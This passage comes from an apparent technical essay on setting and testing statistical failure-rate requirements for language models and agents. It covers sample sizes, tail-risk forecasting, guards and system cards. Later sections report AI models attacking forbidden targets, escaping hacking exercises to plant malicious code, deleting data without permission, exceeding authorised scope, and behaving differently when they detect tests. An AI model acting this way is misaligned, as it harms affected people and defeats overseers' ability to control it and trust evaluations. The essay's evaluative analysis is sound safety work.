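The toy detector that is blind at night reaches this maximum. The distance between its first profile and the taxi firm's is 0.65, and its failure rate rose by exactly 65 percentage points.

A small gap in the test can therefore invalidate a strict result. Suppose a model answers 2,995 test questions without a failure, which supports a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, but none of the questions are about medicine doses. If such questions make up 1% of real use and the model gets them all wrong, its true failure rate could be about 1.1%, eleven times the limit. To support a limit of one in a million by this bound alone, the testers would have to know that the distributions of test questions and real use differed by less than one in a million.

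This distance is hard to measure for language, because most long messages occur only once. Testers can sort messages into categories and compare the proportions, but the true distance may be larger than the one they measure. For instance, two samples could contain the same share of medical questions, even if those in one are all about colds and those in the other are all about overdoses. Littlewood and Strigini report that some industrial teams drew representative tests and later confirmed their predictions in service. They also warn that test results from one environment could not predict reliability in another.

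### Tests that resemble each other

The sample-size formula also assumes independent tests. Suppose testers write 100 prompts and collect 20 responses to each, giving 2,000 results. If a prompt is difficult, many of its 20 responses may fail together, so the results contain less information than 2,000 independent tests.

To calculate how much less, let each result have variance $\sigma^2$ and let any two results in the same cluster of $m$ have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the cluster's average is then $\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$, whereas for independent results it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Dividing the number of results by the factor in brackets gives the effective sample size:

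$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{2000}{1+19\times 0.2} \approx 417.$$

The 2,000 responses therefore estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 417 independent ones. If no response failed, the testers could claim a limit of roughly 0.7% instead of 0.15%. This is a rough guide, because the correction describes the precision of an estimated average, not the probability of seeing no failures. Writing more prompts would improve the estimate more than collecting more responses to the same prompts, which would help little because, with this correlation, 100 prompts can never be worth more than 500 independent tests.

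Driving data have the same problem, as Patel and Jung found when they counted whole recordings instead of frames. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned movement. In their made-up log, the distance to an object ahead falls from 24.6 to 20.9 metres over six consecutive decisions, so the decisions are hardly six separate demands. Salako and Muhammad accept that independence is "only approximate, at best".

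Salako and Muhammad also show that a log can be too coarse. If it records failures without their type, an assessor can't tell a needless intervention from a missed danger, and the conclusions can be dangerously optimistic even under cautious assumptions. Similarly, if a chatbot log records only "failed", an assessor can't tell whether the model refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one.

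### Systems that change after the test

A test result applies to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the resulting increase in failures has no upper limit. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence carries over to a new version, or to the same car in a new city. Suppose the first version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim in their example. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original because the engineers' prior confidence was in the first version's design,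 and for the second version they have only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

In the mailing-list discussion, Strigini agrees that it is normally wrong to assume that the system and its environment stay the same. He still considers the calculation useful, because a claim that lacks enough evidence even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic. Language models often change between test and use, since developers retrain them and each deployment alters the configuration. Evidence from the old version then counts only to the extent that someone can justify applying it to the new one.

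### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Other methods try to estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting to see them. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use the randomness in a language model's responses. A prompt that gets one safe response might always be harmless, or it might produce a dangerous response once in a thousand attempts. The researchers measure a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and study the prompts where it is highest.

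Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. This is roughly what a developer should expect from the worst of $n$ prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores in the test and the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. In terms of probabilities, the line is a power law:

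$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}.$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ come from the fit. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 elicits the behaviour with probability 0.0045%, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 0.67%. The left-hand side then falls from 10 to 5. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst in 10,000 will have a probability of about 8% and the worst in 100,000 about 29%. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failure.

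In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give a particular harmful answer. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

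The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude across all settings, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Jones and colleagues' method was still better than the simpler one they compared it with, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

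They also forecast the probability that at least one response among all the queries would be harmful. This can be high even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is about 63%. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, they sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

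The method has several weaknesses as evidence for a requirement. With only ten prompts, chance can affect the fitted line, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the power law holds. Deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, while a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but could not check. They list error margins as future work, so a forecast does not yet provide the confidence level that a requirement needs.

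They also assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Their simulated users do not change their prompts in response to the model, as real attackers do over repeated attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen prompts, but these also come from the same distribution as the evaluation set. Its data consist of 309 harmful requests, each in 25 wordings. The researchers divided these prompts at random, so most of the "unseen" ones were probably rewordings of requests in the evaluation set.

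Newer methods need less computation to measure very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a rare event into stages and multiplies together the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. Six stages with a one-in-ten chance each would give one in a million, and a few hundred samples per stage can estimate each of those chances. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts sampling towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in the failure. Such methods could greatly reduce the computation needed to check a limit of one in a million for a known failure and a stated distribution, but they do not make that distribution match real use.

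### A proposed certificate for regulators

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators use statistical limits to approve AI systems. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to show that risk is acceptable but don't define acceptable risk numerically. Under their proposal, a public authority would set the maximum failure probability and the range of input variations to cover. The developer would then have to show that an upper bound on the system's failure rate is within the limit, and repeat the test after any material change to the system or its use.

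The test starts with inputs that the system classifies correctly. Software makes many small random changes to each input and, after each change, records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the software uses it to calculate how often a change would cause an error. It then averages the results across inputs and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

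The test uses only inputs that the system already classifies correctly, so it measures how often small changes to those inputs cause errors. The result does not bound the total failure rate, which also includes inputs that the system misclassifies without any change.

The proposed limits also look out of reach. Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an emergency-braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but report no measurements. They say that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give the figure. For a margin $t$, Hoeffding's inequality requires $n \ge \ln(1/\alpha)/(2t^2)$, which is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ inputs at 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion. Under the failure-free formula, 4.6 billion would be enough. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could prevent developers from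 certifying systems that are safe enough.

The researchers are less confident in the method for language than for images. When they changed single characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, the model's confidence values often did not follow a normal distribution, even after a mathematical correction, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The method was still accurate in one exhaustive check, where it estimated that 94.44% of the altered inputs kept the right answer and the true figure was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

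Levy and Perl suggest replacing words with others of similar meaning, which usually restores the normal distribution. But this changes what the certificate covers, and users will still make typing errors. The other fallback is to check every possible variation, which they consider intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. Their certificate also excludes deliberate attacks and any input outside the agreed range. They list governing general-purpose models among the problems it leaves open.

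## Arguments about systems with no stated input boundary

The statistical methods above all start from a specified distribution. Some researchers argue that nobody can yet specify one for an agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) begin with the classical definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated operating conditions. This definition depends on a clear idea of failure, an operational profile and a bounded set of conditions, and they consider all three ill-defined for agents at present.

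Other writers add reasons of their own. Put together, the case against distribution-relative requirements for these systems runs as follows:

1. Such a requirement needs a definition of failure, a distribution of demands and a set of operating conditions.
2. Nobody can define failure for a system that people use for almost anything.
3. Nobody can specify the distribution. The possible inputs are too numerous and have no stated boundary, people change what they ask as the system improves, and an agent's own actions produce some of its later inputs.
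4. The operating conditions keep changing.
5. A distribution-relative requirement therefore cannot specify a general-purpose model or an agent.

Rabanser and colleagues do not go this far. They see modern safety standards as a reason to eventually define these things for agents, and they point out that software reliability engineers counted defects before they had a mature theory.

Suppose a company uses the same model in two services. One, similar to a service Zhao describes, is a billing assistant that answers customers' questions from an account summary and policy documents but cannot change an account. The other is a web agent that compares products, fills in forms and books travel for its users.

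### Can anyone define failure?

According to Rabanser and colleagues, failure is ambiguous because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce a result that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated constraint. In one of their examples, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered the booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nobody is harmed, but a stranger who guessed a reference could change a booking the same way.

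The airline can resolve this ambiguity by counting a skipped identity check as a failure whatever the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues similarly score completed tasks and broken rules separately in their tests. The company with the billing assistant could count wrong amounts and disclosed account details as failures, but it would also have to decide how to treat conversations that customers abandon. Zhao considers it an open question whether independent assessors given the same definition would classify the same outcomes as failures.

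The web agent is harder, because users leave so much unsaid. Someone who asks for a cheap flight to Rome may object to a 5 a.m. departure, or to the agent giving a passport number to an unfamiliar website. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures at design time, so testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for safety-critical uses. This is a good objection to any claim about an agent's total failure rate. But a limit on one named failure, such as paying without the user's permission, can be set without listing the others. SMIRK's developers also set limits for only two hazards.

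The difficulty is more serious for the model alone. A frank answer about lethal doses may be correct in a service for poisons specialists but a failure in a homework helper. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that the hazards of a general-purpose system depend on how people use it. They add that it will face more demands than any single application, so it should need stronger assurance, even though this is harder to obtain.

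### Too many inputs to check

Language models and pedestrian detectors both have an enormous number of possible inputs, and even a tiny image has far more possible versions than a fairly long message. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about $10^{24{,}000}$ possible versions. A message of 1,000 pieces of text, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about $10^{4{,}700}$.

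The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula for failure-free tests either. A 1% limit requires the same 299 failure-free results whether there are a thousand possible inputs or $10^{4{,}700}$. A large input set rules out exhaustive testing and allows rare failures that a sample misses, but the requirement can still be tested.

The lack of a stated input boundary makes the distribution of inputs harder to describe. Zhao suggests grouping messages into demands such as "dispute a late fee", and then modelling how customers word each one. The wording matters because a language model can have different failure rates on two wordings of the same question, whereas a calculator can treat "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum because its programmers made it ignore spaces. Testers therefore need evidence about how often customers ask each question and how often they use each wording.

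Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, doubts that random-failure statistics suit software at all. Hardware parts wear out or break at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a design fault causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise, until somebody changes the design. She concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and that trying to do so distracts from finding the faults.

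Zhao replies that a language model is still software, and that reliability engineers have long used probability for software with systematic faults. The assessor does not know which inputs trigger a fault or which inputs users will send next, so failures are uncertain even if the program always gives the same output for the same input. He thinks language models require more careful modelling but not a new meaning of reliability.

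This answers the objection to using probability, but not Khlaaf's concern about the evidence. Conventional safety software often has a target probability of failure too, but developers support the claim that it meets the target mainly by following increasingly rigorous methods, such as formal verification, rather than by observing failures. Khlaaf points out that many of these methods do not transfer to machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The safety argument for a language model therefore has to rely more on testing than the argument for an aircraft's control software does.

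### No stated boundary

General-purpose models have no equivalent of a car's ODD, and Khlaaf argues that they have too many possible applications for their risks to be tractable to assess. She compares them with aircraft, which regulators certify by testing a particular design against particular requirements, with no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She therefore proposes assessing each intended use separately, based on an ODD for that use.

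Her ODD covers the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these to find hazards. In one example, they combine health care, training data and race, and identify the hazard of a skin-cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancers on darker skin because its training data include too few examples of them.

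For the billing assistant, an ODD might permit questions from logged-in customers about their own bills, in two languages. This would help the company define failure and choose slices to test, but it would not provide the distribution. Khlaaf's ODD lists categories without frequencies, and she leaves the likelihood of hazards outside the scope of her paper. The toy detector had failure rates of 5% and 70% under two profiles within the same ODD. Customers can also type questions outside the ODD, such as one about medicine, so the company needs software that recognises such questions, and that software will make mistakes too.

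A distribution can exist without a written boundary. Once the billing assistant is running, customers send it certain questions in certain proportions, whether or not anyone has described them. Suppose it handles 200,000 conversations in October. An auditor who picks 299 of them at random, judges each correctly and finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that the assistant failed in no more than 1% of October's conversations. The auditor does not need a list of topics. The conversations also do not need to be independent of each other, because the auditor selected them at random from the complete record.

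But the result covers only October. To apply it to November, the auditor must assume that customers and the service will stay much the same. The result also arrives after customers have experienced any failures, so it cannot justify launching the service. Before the launch, the company would have to estimate the distribution from a trial or from the questions that customers ask its human staff.

An actual distribution is less useful for the model as a whole. Requests from all its deployments form a distribution, but the average failure rate may not describe any particular service. If billing assistants send 99% of the requests and fail 0.1% of the time, while a legal-drafting service sends the other 1% and fails 20% of the time, the overall failure rate is about 0.3%. The model would meet a 1% limit even though one in five legal drafts was bad. The mix of requests would also change whenever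 a large customer joined or left.

Without a stated input boundary, no single statistical requirement can cover every use of a general-purpose model. Each possible input distribution has its own failures and tolerable failure rate, and nothing in the model determines which distribution to use. A requirement for a particular deployment still has a definite meaning, although the missing boundary makes the distribution harder to establish.

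### Users and conditions that change

People may bring harder problems to a system that has handled the easy ones well. Zhao observes that use changes over time, as do Rabanser and colleagues, but neither measures how much of the change is a response to better systems.

Some made-up figures show why this matters. Suppose the billing assistant fails on 1% of simple questions and 10% of disputes, and that disputes make up 10% of its work. Its overall failure rate is 1.9%. A new version halves both rates, so on the same mix of questions it fails only 0.95% of the time. Customers notice the improvement and start bringing it disputes that they used to settle by phone. When disputes reach 40% of its work, the failure rate is

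$$0.60 \times 0.5\% + 0.40 \times 5\% = 2.3\%.$$

If the limit is 2%, the new version exceeds it in use, even though it is better than the old one at both kinds of question and passed a test on the old mix. The requirement is still meaningful because it applies to the questions customers will send to the new version, but testers cannot sample those questions until customers have used it.

One precaution is to set a separate limit for each kind of question, because a change in the mix does not affect the failure rate within each kind. This works as long as the disputes themselves do not become harder. Zhao also suggests working with a set of plausible profiles when nobody can justify a single one. If $\mathcal{P}$ is that set, a cautious requirement would be

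$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_x P(x)\,F(x) \le \varepsilon.$$

With disputes making up anywhere from 10% to 40% of the work, the new version would fail a 2% limit before release instead of afterwards. However, the set must be wide enough to include what customers do, and almost any system would fail if the set were very wide.

Developers can also release a system in stages. For conventional systems, Bloomfield and Rushby describe developers first supporting a claim about one year of use by a few copies, then using that year's record to support a wider release. If assessors are already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, a period of testing without failure can support a prediction that the system will run without failure for roughly ten times as long. But developers of machine-learned components may have no grounds for such a strong prior. A wider release may also attract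 different users from the first one.

Cars have a version of the same problem. Pedestrians who learn that automated cars always brake might step into the road more readily, which would raise the rate of dangerous encounters.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that an agent behaves partly at random, and that the range of conditions it can handle shifts as the surrounding software and data change. $F(x)$ can be a probability, so it can account for the randomness. Changing conditions, however, limit how long a result remains valid, so Zhao would attach each claim to a particular version of the service, a review date and a list of changes that require a new assessment. The company can do this fairly easily for the billing assistant, whose documents and instructions it controls. It has much less control over the web agent's conditions, since any shop can redesign its checkout page overnight.

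### Inputs that the agent produces

Bensalem and colleagues point out that an agent's plans influence the world and therefore what the agent observes next. A web agent that follows a misleading advertisement will see pages that a more careful agent would not open. If each page counts as a demand, the distribution of demands depends on the agent under test, so testers cannot collect a representative sample of pages in advance.

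This circularity largely disappears if the demand is the whole task. Let $x$ be the user's request together with the state of the websites and accounts when the agent starts. Let $\tau$ be a complete sequence of actions and observations, and let $L(\tau)$ equal 1 if that sequence counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

$$F(x) = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau \mid x)\,L(\tau).$$

The distribution $D$ now covers requests and starting states, which exist before the agent does anything. The agent's choices affect $F(x)$, not $D$, so two agents can face the same distribution of tasks even if they visit different pages. Zhao likewise proposes treating an agent's complete task as the unit, with rules for when it ends and what resets before the next one. Driving has the same structure, because braking changes what the camera records next. This is partly why SMIRK's tests on stored images could not replace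 simulator runs of the complete system.

However, testing takes more work, because testers need websites, real or simulated, that respond to what the agent does, and a task of 50 steps counts as only one demand. Small error rates also accumulate. If each of the 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of ruining the task, the agent will fail about 40% of the time. The rate could be higher if one mistake makes the next more likely. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became argumentative and made emotional declarations to users in some long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length, which put a boundary on the demand.

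Treating the task as the demand works less well when tasks are not separate. If the web agent remembers earlier work or leaves a half-finished booking behind, the next task starts from there, and the distribution of starting states again depends on the agent. Testers could use a longer demand, such as a month of one person's use, but they would then have far fewer demands to test. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating failure probabilities from such dependent records as an open problem, and Zhao says that a full method for assessing the reliability of agents does not yet exist. When a system produces its own inputs, a requirement defined relative to an input distribution is much harder to test, and it may be untestable in practice for an agent with a long memory.

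### Guards and smaller domains

For some failures, engineers can avoid relying on the distribution. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that engineers must understand a critical component almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with *guards*, simpler components that check its behaviour and override it when necessary. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave that area and take over the controls, regardless of the AI's inputs or outputs.

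A guard like this can support a worst-case requirement, so its guarantee holds whichever demands occur. For the web agent, a separate program could block every payment that the user has not confirmed, whichever websites the agent visits. The guarantee would not cover unwise payments that the user confirms, and users may approve whatever the agent suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automated systems tend either to ignore them or to trust them completely.

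The method has a more basic limit when the guard needs AI to recognise a failure. In a self-driving car, a program that checks planned movements against the AI's picture of the road will miss a pedestrian the AI hasn't detected. A guard against biased or misleading text also needs AI, because it has to interpret the text. Adding a second, differently trained AI as a guard probably helps, but it is hard to show how much, because some inputs are so difficult that both will fail.

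Bloomfield and Rushby also propose dividing the operating domain into *micro-ODDs*, each small enough to suit a particular guard. A car might rely on radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, while on a motorway it might slow down earlier, using cameras that look further ahead. A simple detector would recognise the situation and select the guard. A web agent could have separate domains for reading public pages, using a bank account and paying at a checkout, each with its own permissions. Software could often recognise these from the website's address and the action the agent requests. A program could then enforce some boundaries on the agent, although the pages inside them could still contain anything.

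Bensalem and colleagues propose a more elaborate arrangement of separate layers that check an agent's plan, the situation in which it would act and its physical movements. They define an agent's ODD as a set of permitted states of the world, including who has authority and which areas are private. In their example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms, but one is closed for a clinical procedure, so the second layer blocks that visit. If each layer's guarantee holds with probability 99%, all three hold together with probability at least 97%, however their failures are related. But each 99% has to refer to some population of tasks, so unless the layers are perfect, the guarantee still depends on a task distribution, which the guards seemed to make unnecessary.

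The input distribution matters even with perfect guards, because a safe system also has to be useful. A car that brakes for every shadow is unacceptable, as is a web agent that asks for confirmation at every click, and how often a system interrupts itself needlessly depends on the conditions it meets. Developers can therefore use guards for some failures and statistical requirements for others. Bloomfield and Rushby think that statistically valid testing could provide enough assurance for specific applications that need only modest confidence, particularly alongside careful design and checks during operation. The billing assistant could be one of these applications. A guard could check the web agent's payments, but no simple program can tell whether the agent has passed on a convincing lie from a page it has read. The company would need a low rate of that failure over a distribution that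 website owners can change on purpose.

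## How developers, regulators and buyers use pass rates as requirements

A company that builds a billing assistant or a web agent usually buys access to another firm's model. Much of the public evidence about that model's behavior is in its *system card*, where the developer describes its tests and safeguards. The developer may report a score there for information, or to compare the model with an earlier one. A score becomes a requirement when a developer, a law or a buyer sets a minimum.

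### How developers build a safety score

Safety tests for language models usually produce two scores. The first is the share of harmful requests that the model responds to within the developer's policy. The second is the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that it wrongly refuses, an error developers call over-refusal. The second score shows when a model does well on the first only by refusing too much.

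Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, responded harmlessly to 99.71% of harmful requests. It wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for its predecessor. The tests covered subjects such as weapons, surveillance, child safety and elections.

Anthropic measured these rates with nearly the same standing instructions it gives the model in its own chat service. A firm that builds a billing assistant would write its own instructions, and Anthropic advises such firms to add their own safeguards. Refusal rates also depend on the type of task. Haiku 5.5 refused only 84.3% of malicious requests when it worked as a coding agent.

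The 99.71% score also leaves out how often users make harmful requests. If the test requests resemble the harmful ones that users send, a model with this score will give about 29 harmful responses per million requests when one request in 100 is harmful, and about 0.3 per million when one in 10,000 is.

OpenAI takes many of its test prompts from real use. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, uses a test set called Production Benchmarks. The conversations represent difficult examples from production data, the records of OpenAI's live services, and OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The score is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI introduced the set because models were getting nearly everything right on its older tests.

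The prompts therefore come from real use, but not in the proportions in which users send them, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This is a fault-finding test, in the terms used for the toy detector. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) has separate entries for challenging and representative prompts. The matching section of the Astra card covers challenging prompts, users under 18 and agents, but has no part on representative prompts.

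Some measurements come from ordinary use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has filters that block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early product testing than those of Fable 5.1. But a count of blocks doesn't show how much of the drop is harmless requests that the filters now correctly allow and how much is harmful ones that they now miss. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, but evidence for that would have to come from a different test.

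### Better than the previous model

In its section on challenging prompts, OpenAI writes that it tests the model without additional safeguards so that its underlying behaviour meets "our safety bar", but the section gives no minimum score. The company reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all the safety evaluations.

Anthropic makes the same kind of comparison but does not withhold a model over every decline. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, the new model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Anthropic still released it, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026)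 emphasises its record score on a separate audit of behaviour across thousands of simulated scenarios.

A developer may have good reasons to accept a small decline on one test for gains on others. But if nobody sets a limit, small declines can accumulate over several releases. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi noticed some slippage in the safeguard scores in Anthropic's November card. He found it odd that Anthropic had allowed this, but he wasn't worried, because most rates were still very high and he suspected that the scoring rules were often wrong and the model right.

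How testers choose prompts can also distort a comparison. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 1% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If testers build a benchmark only from requests the old model failed on, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 99%, even though they are equally reliable. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its fixed set of attack prompts. It expected earlier models to do badly because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat those models. The Production Benchmarks could have the same bias, depending on which models' mistakes went into them.

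Comparing scores across system cards is even harder. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI checked whether the model's output broke OpenAI's policies, while the Astra measure also covers the model's actions. OpenAI reruns older models for its current tables and warns readers against comparing those tables with earlier cards, because the policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI also revised Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks on 22 September, 19 days after publishing Astra's card, because it had misconfigured the tests.

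Anthropic has expressed a similar reservation about tests of ability, saying that small differences between leading models' benchmark scores no longer reliably reflect differences in real work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). A buyer that awards a contract to the highest scorer could therefore be choosing based on a difference that users would not notice.

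### The amendment to the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and amended it six days later. The change log now states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI asks readers to interpret results that show no failures alongside the failures it did observe, the limits of its monitoring, and signs that the model detected it was being tested.

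One of the results with no violations came from a set of very difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI planted a second, easier target that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI added that this result covers two planted services in unusually hard exercises, so it provides limited evidence about other tasks.

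The same card contains a counterexample from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which gave Astra simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra went outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. The institute cautions that Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, and that nobody yet knows how much this influenced its actions. Even so, the same model could have passed or failed a 1% limit, depending on which exercises the testers chose and how they worded the rules.

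A general-purpose model may recognise a test and behave better during it. SMIRK's developers did not have this problem, because their detector could not do so. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way. Help Net Security reports that the two newest Claude models suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic considers their behaviour in real use harder to predict as a result.

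The closest OpenAI came to an acceptance test was a test on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees. For each task, Astra continued the earlier conversation for one turn with simulated tools, and an automated monitor graded the result. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. If the tasks were independent and the monitor made no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence limit on Astra's rate of such actions would be about 0.084%, so the test is large enough to check a fairly strict requirement.

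OpenAI did not set one. It used the result to compare the two models and noted that outside customers may use Astra differently from its staff. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's does. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from failures that the monitor missed.

### Tests that can stop a release

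Some tests can block a model's use or release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that Astra had to go through before employees could use it, but gives no pass mark. Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The tests evidently served as a requirement in that case, but without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or whether Astra would have passed the same test.

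Anthropic's formal thresholds concern what a model can do. For example, under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons would cross a threshold that calls for stronger protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 explains that staff gather evidence from automated tests, expert trials and outside assessments, and that a designated officer then makes the final decision. Zvi objects that Anthropic does not say what result would have changed its decision. In his view, the scores rise with each model, and the company then decides whether they have risen enough.

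One of these thresholds is numerical, a doubling of the pace of AI development. Zvi reports an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace for the model behind Mythos 5.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model had not crossed the threshold. Zvi argues that this evidence cannot rule out a true value above 2. Zhao's hypothetical customer-support service was in the same position, with an estimate below the limit and an upper bound above it. Without a confidence level, a threshold leaves open whether the developer must show that the model is below the limit or a critic must show that it is above, so it is unclear whether the evidence is good enough. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models.

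Outside evaluators do not always check these thresholds either. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and ran five tasks on it. METR says this work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026).

### What European law and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act treats systems with a stated purpose differently from general-purpose models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how its accuracy was measured. Article 9 also requires providers to test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose.

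This is close to a distribution-relative requirement, except that the provider chooses the numbers and the Act mentions no confidence level. The duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

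Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. The article sets no pass mark and does not require developers to choose one. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with the code of practice that accompanies these rules and with a Californian law on advanced models.

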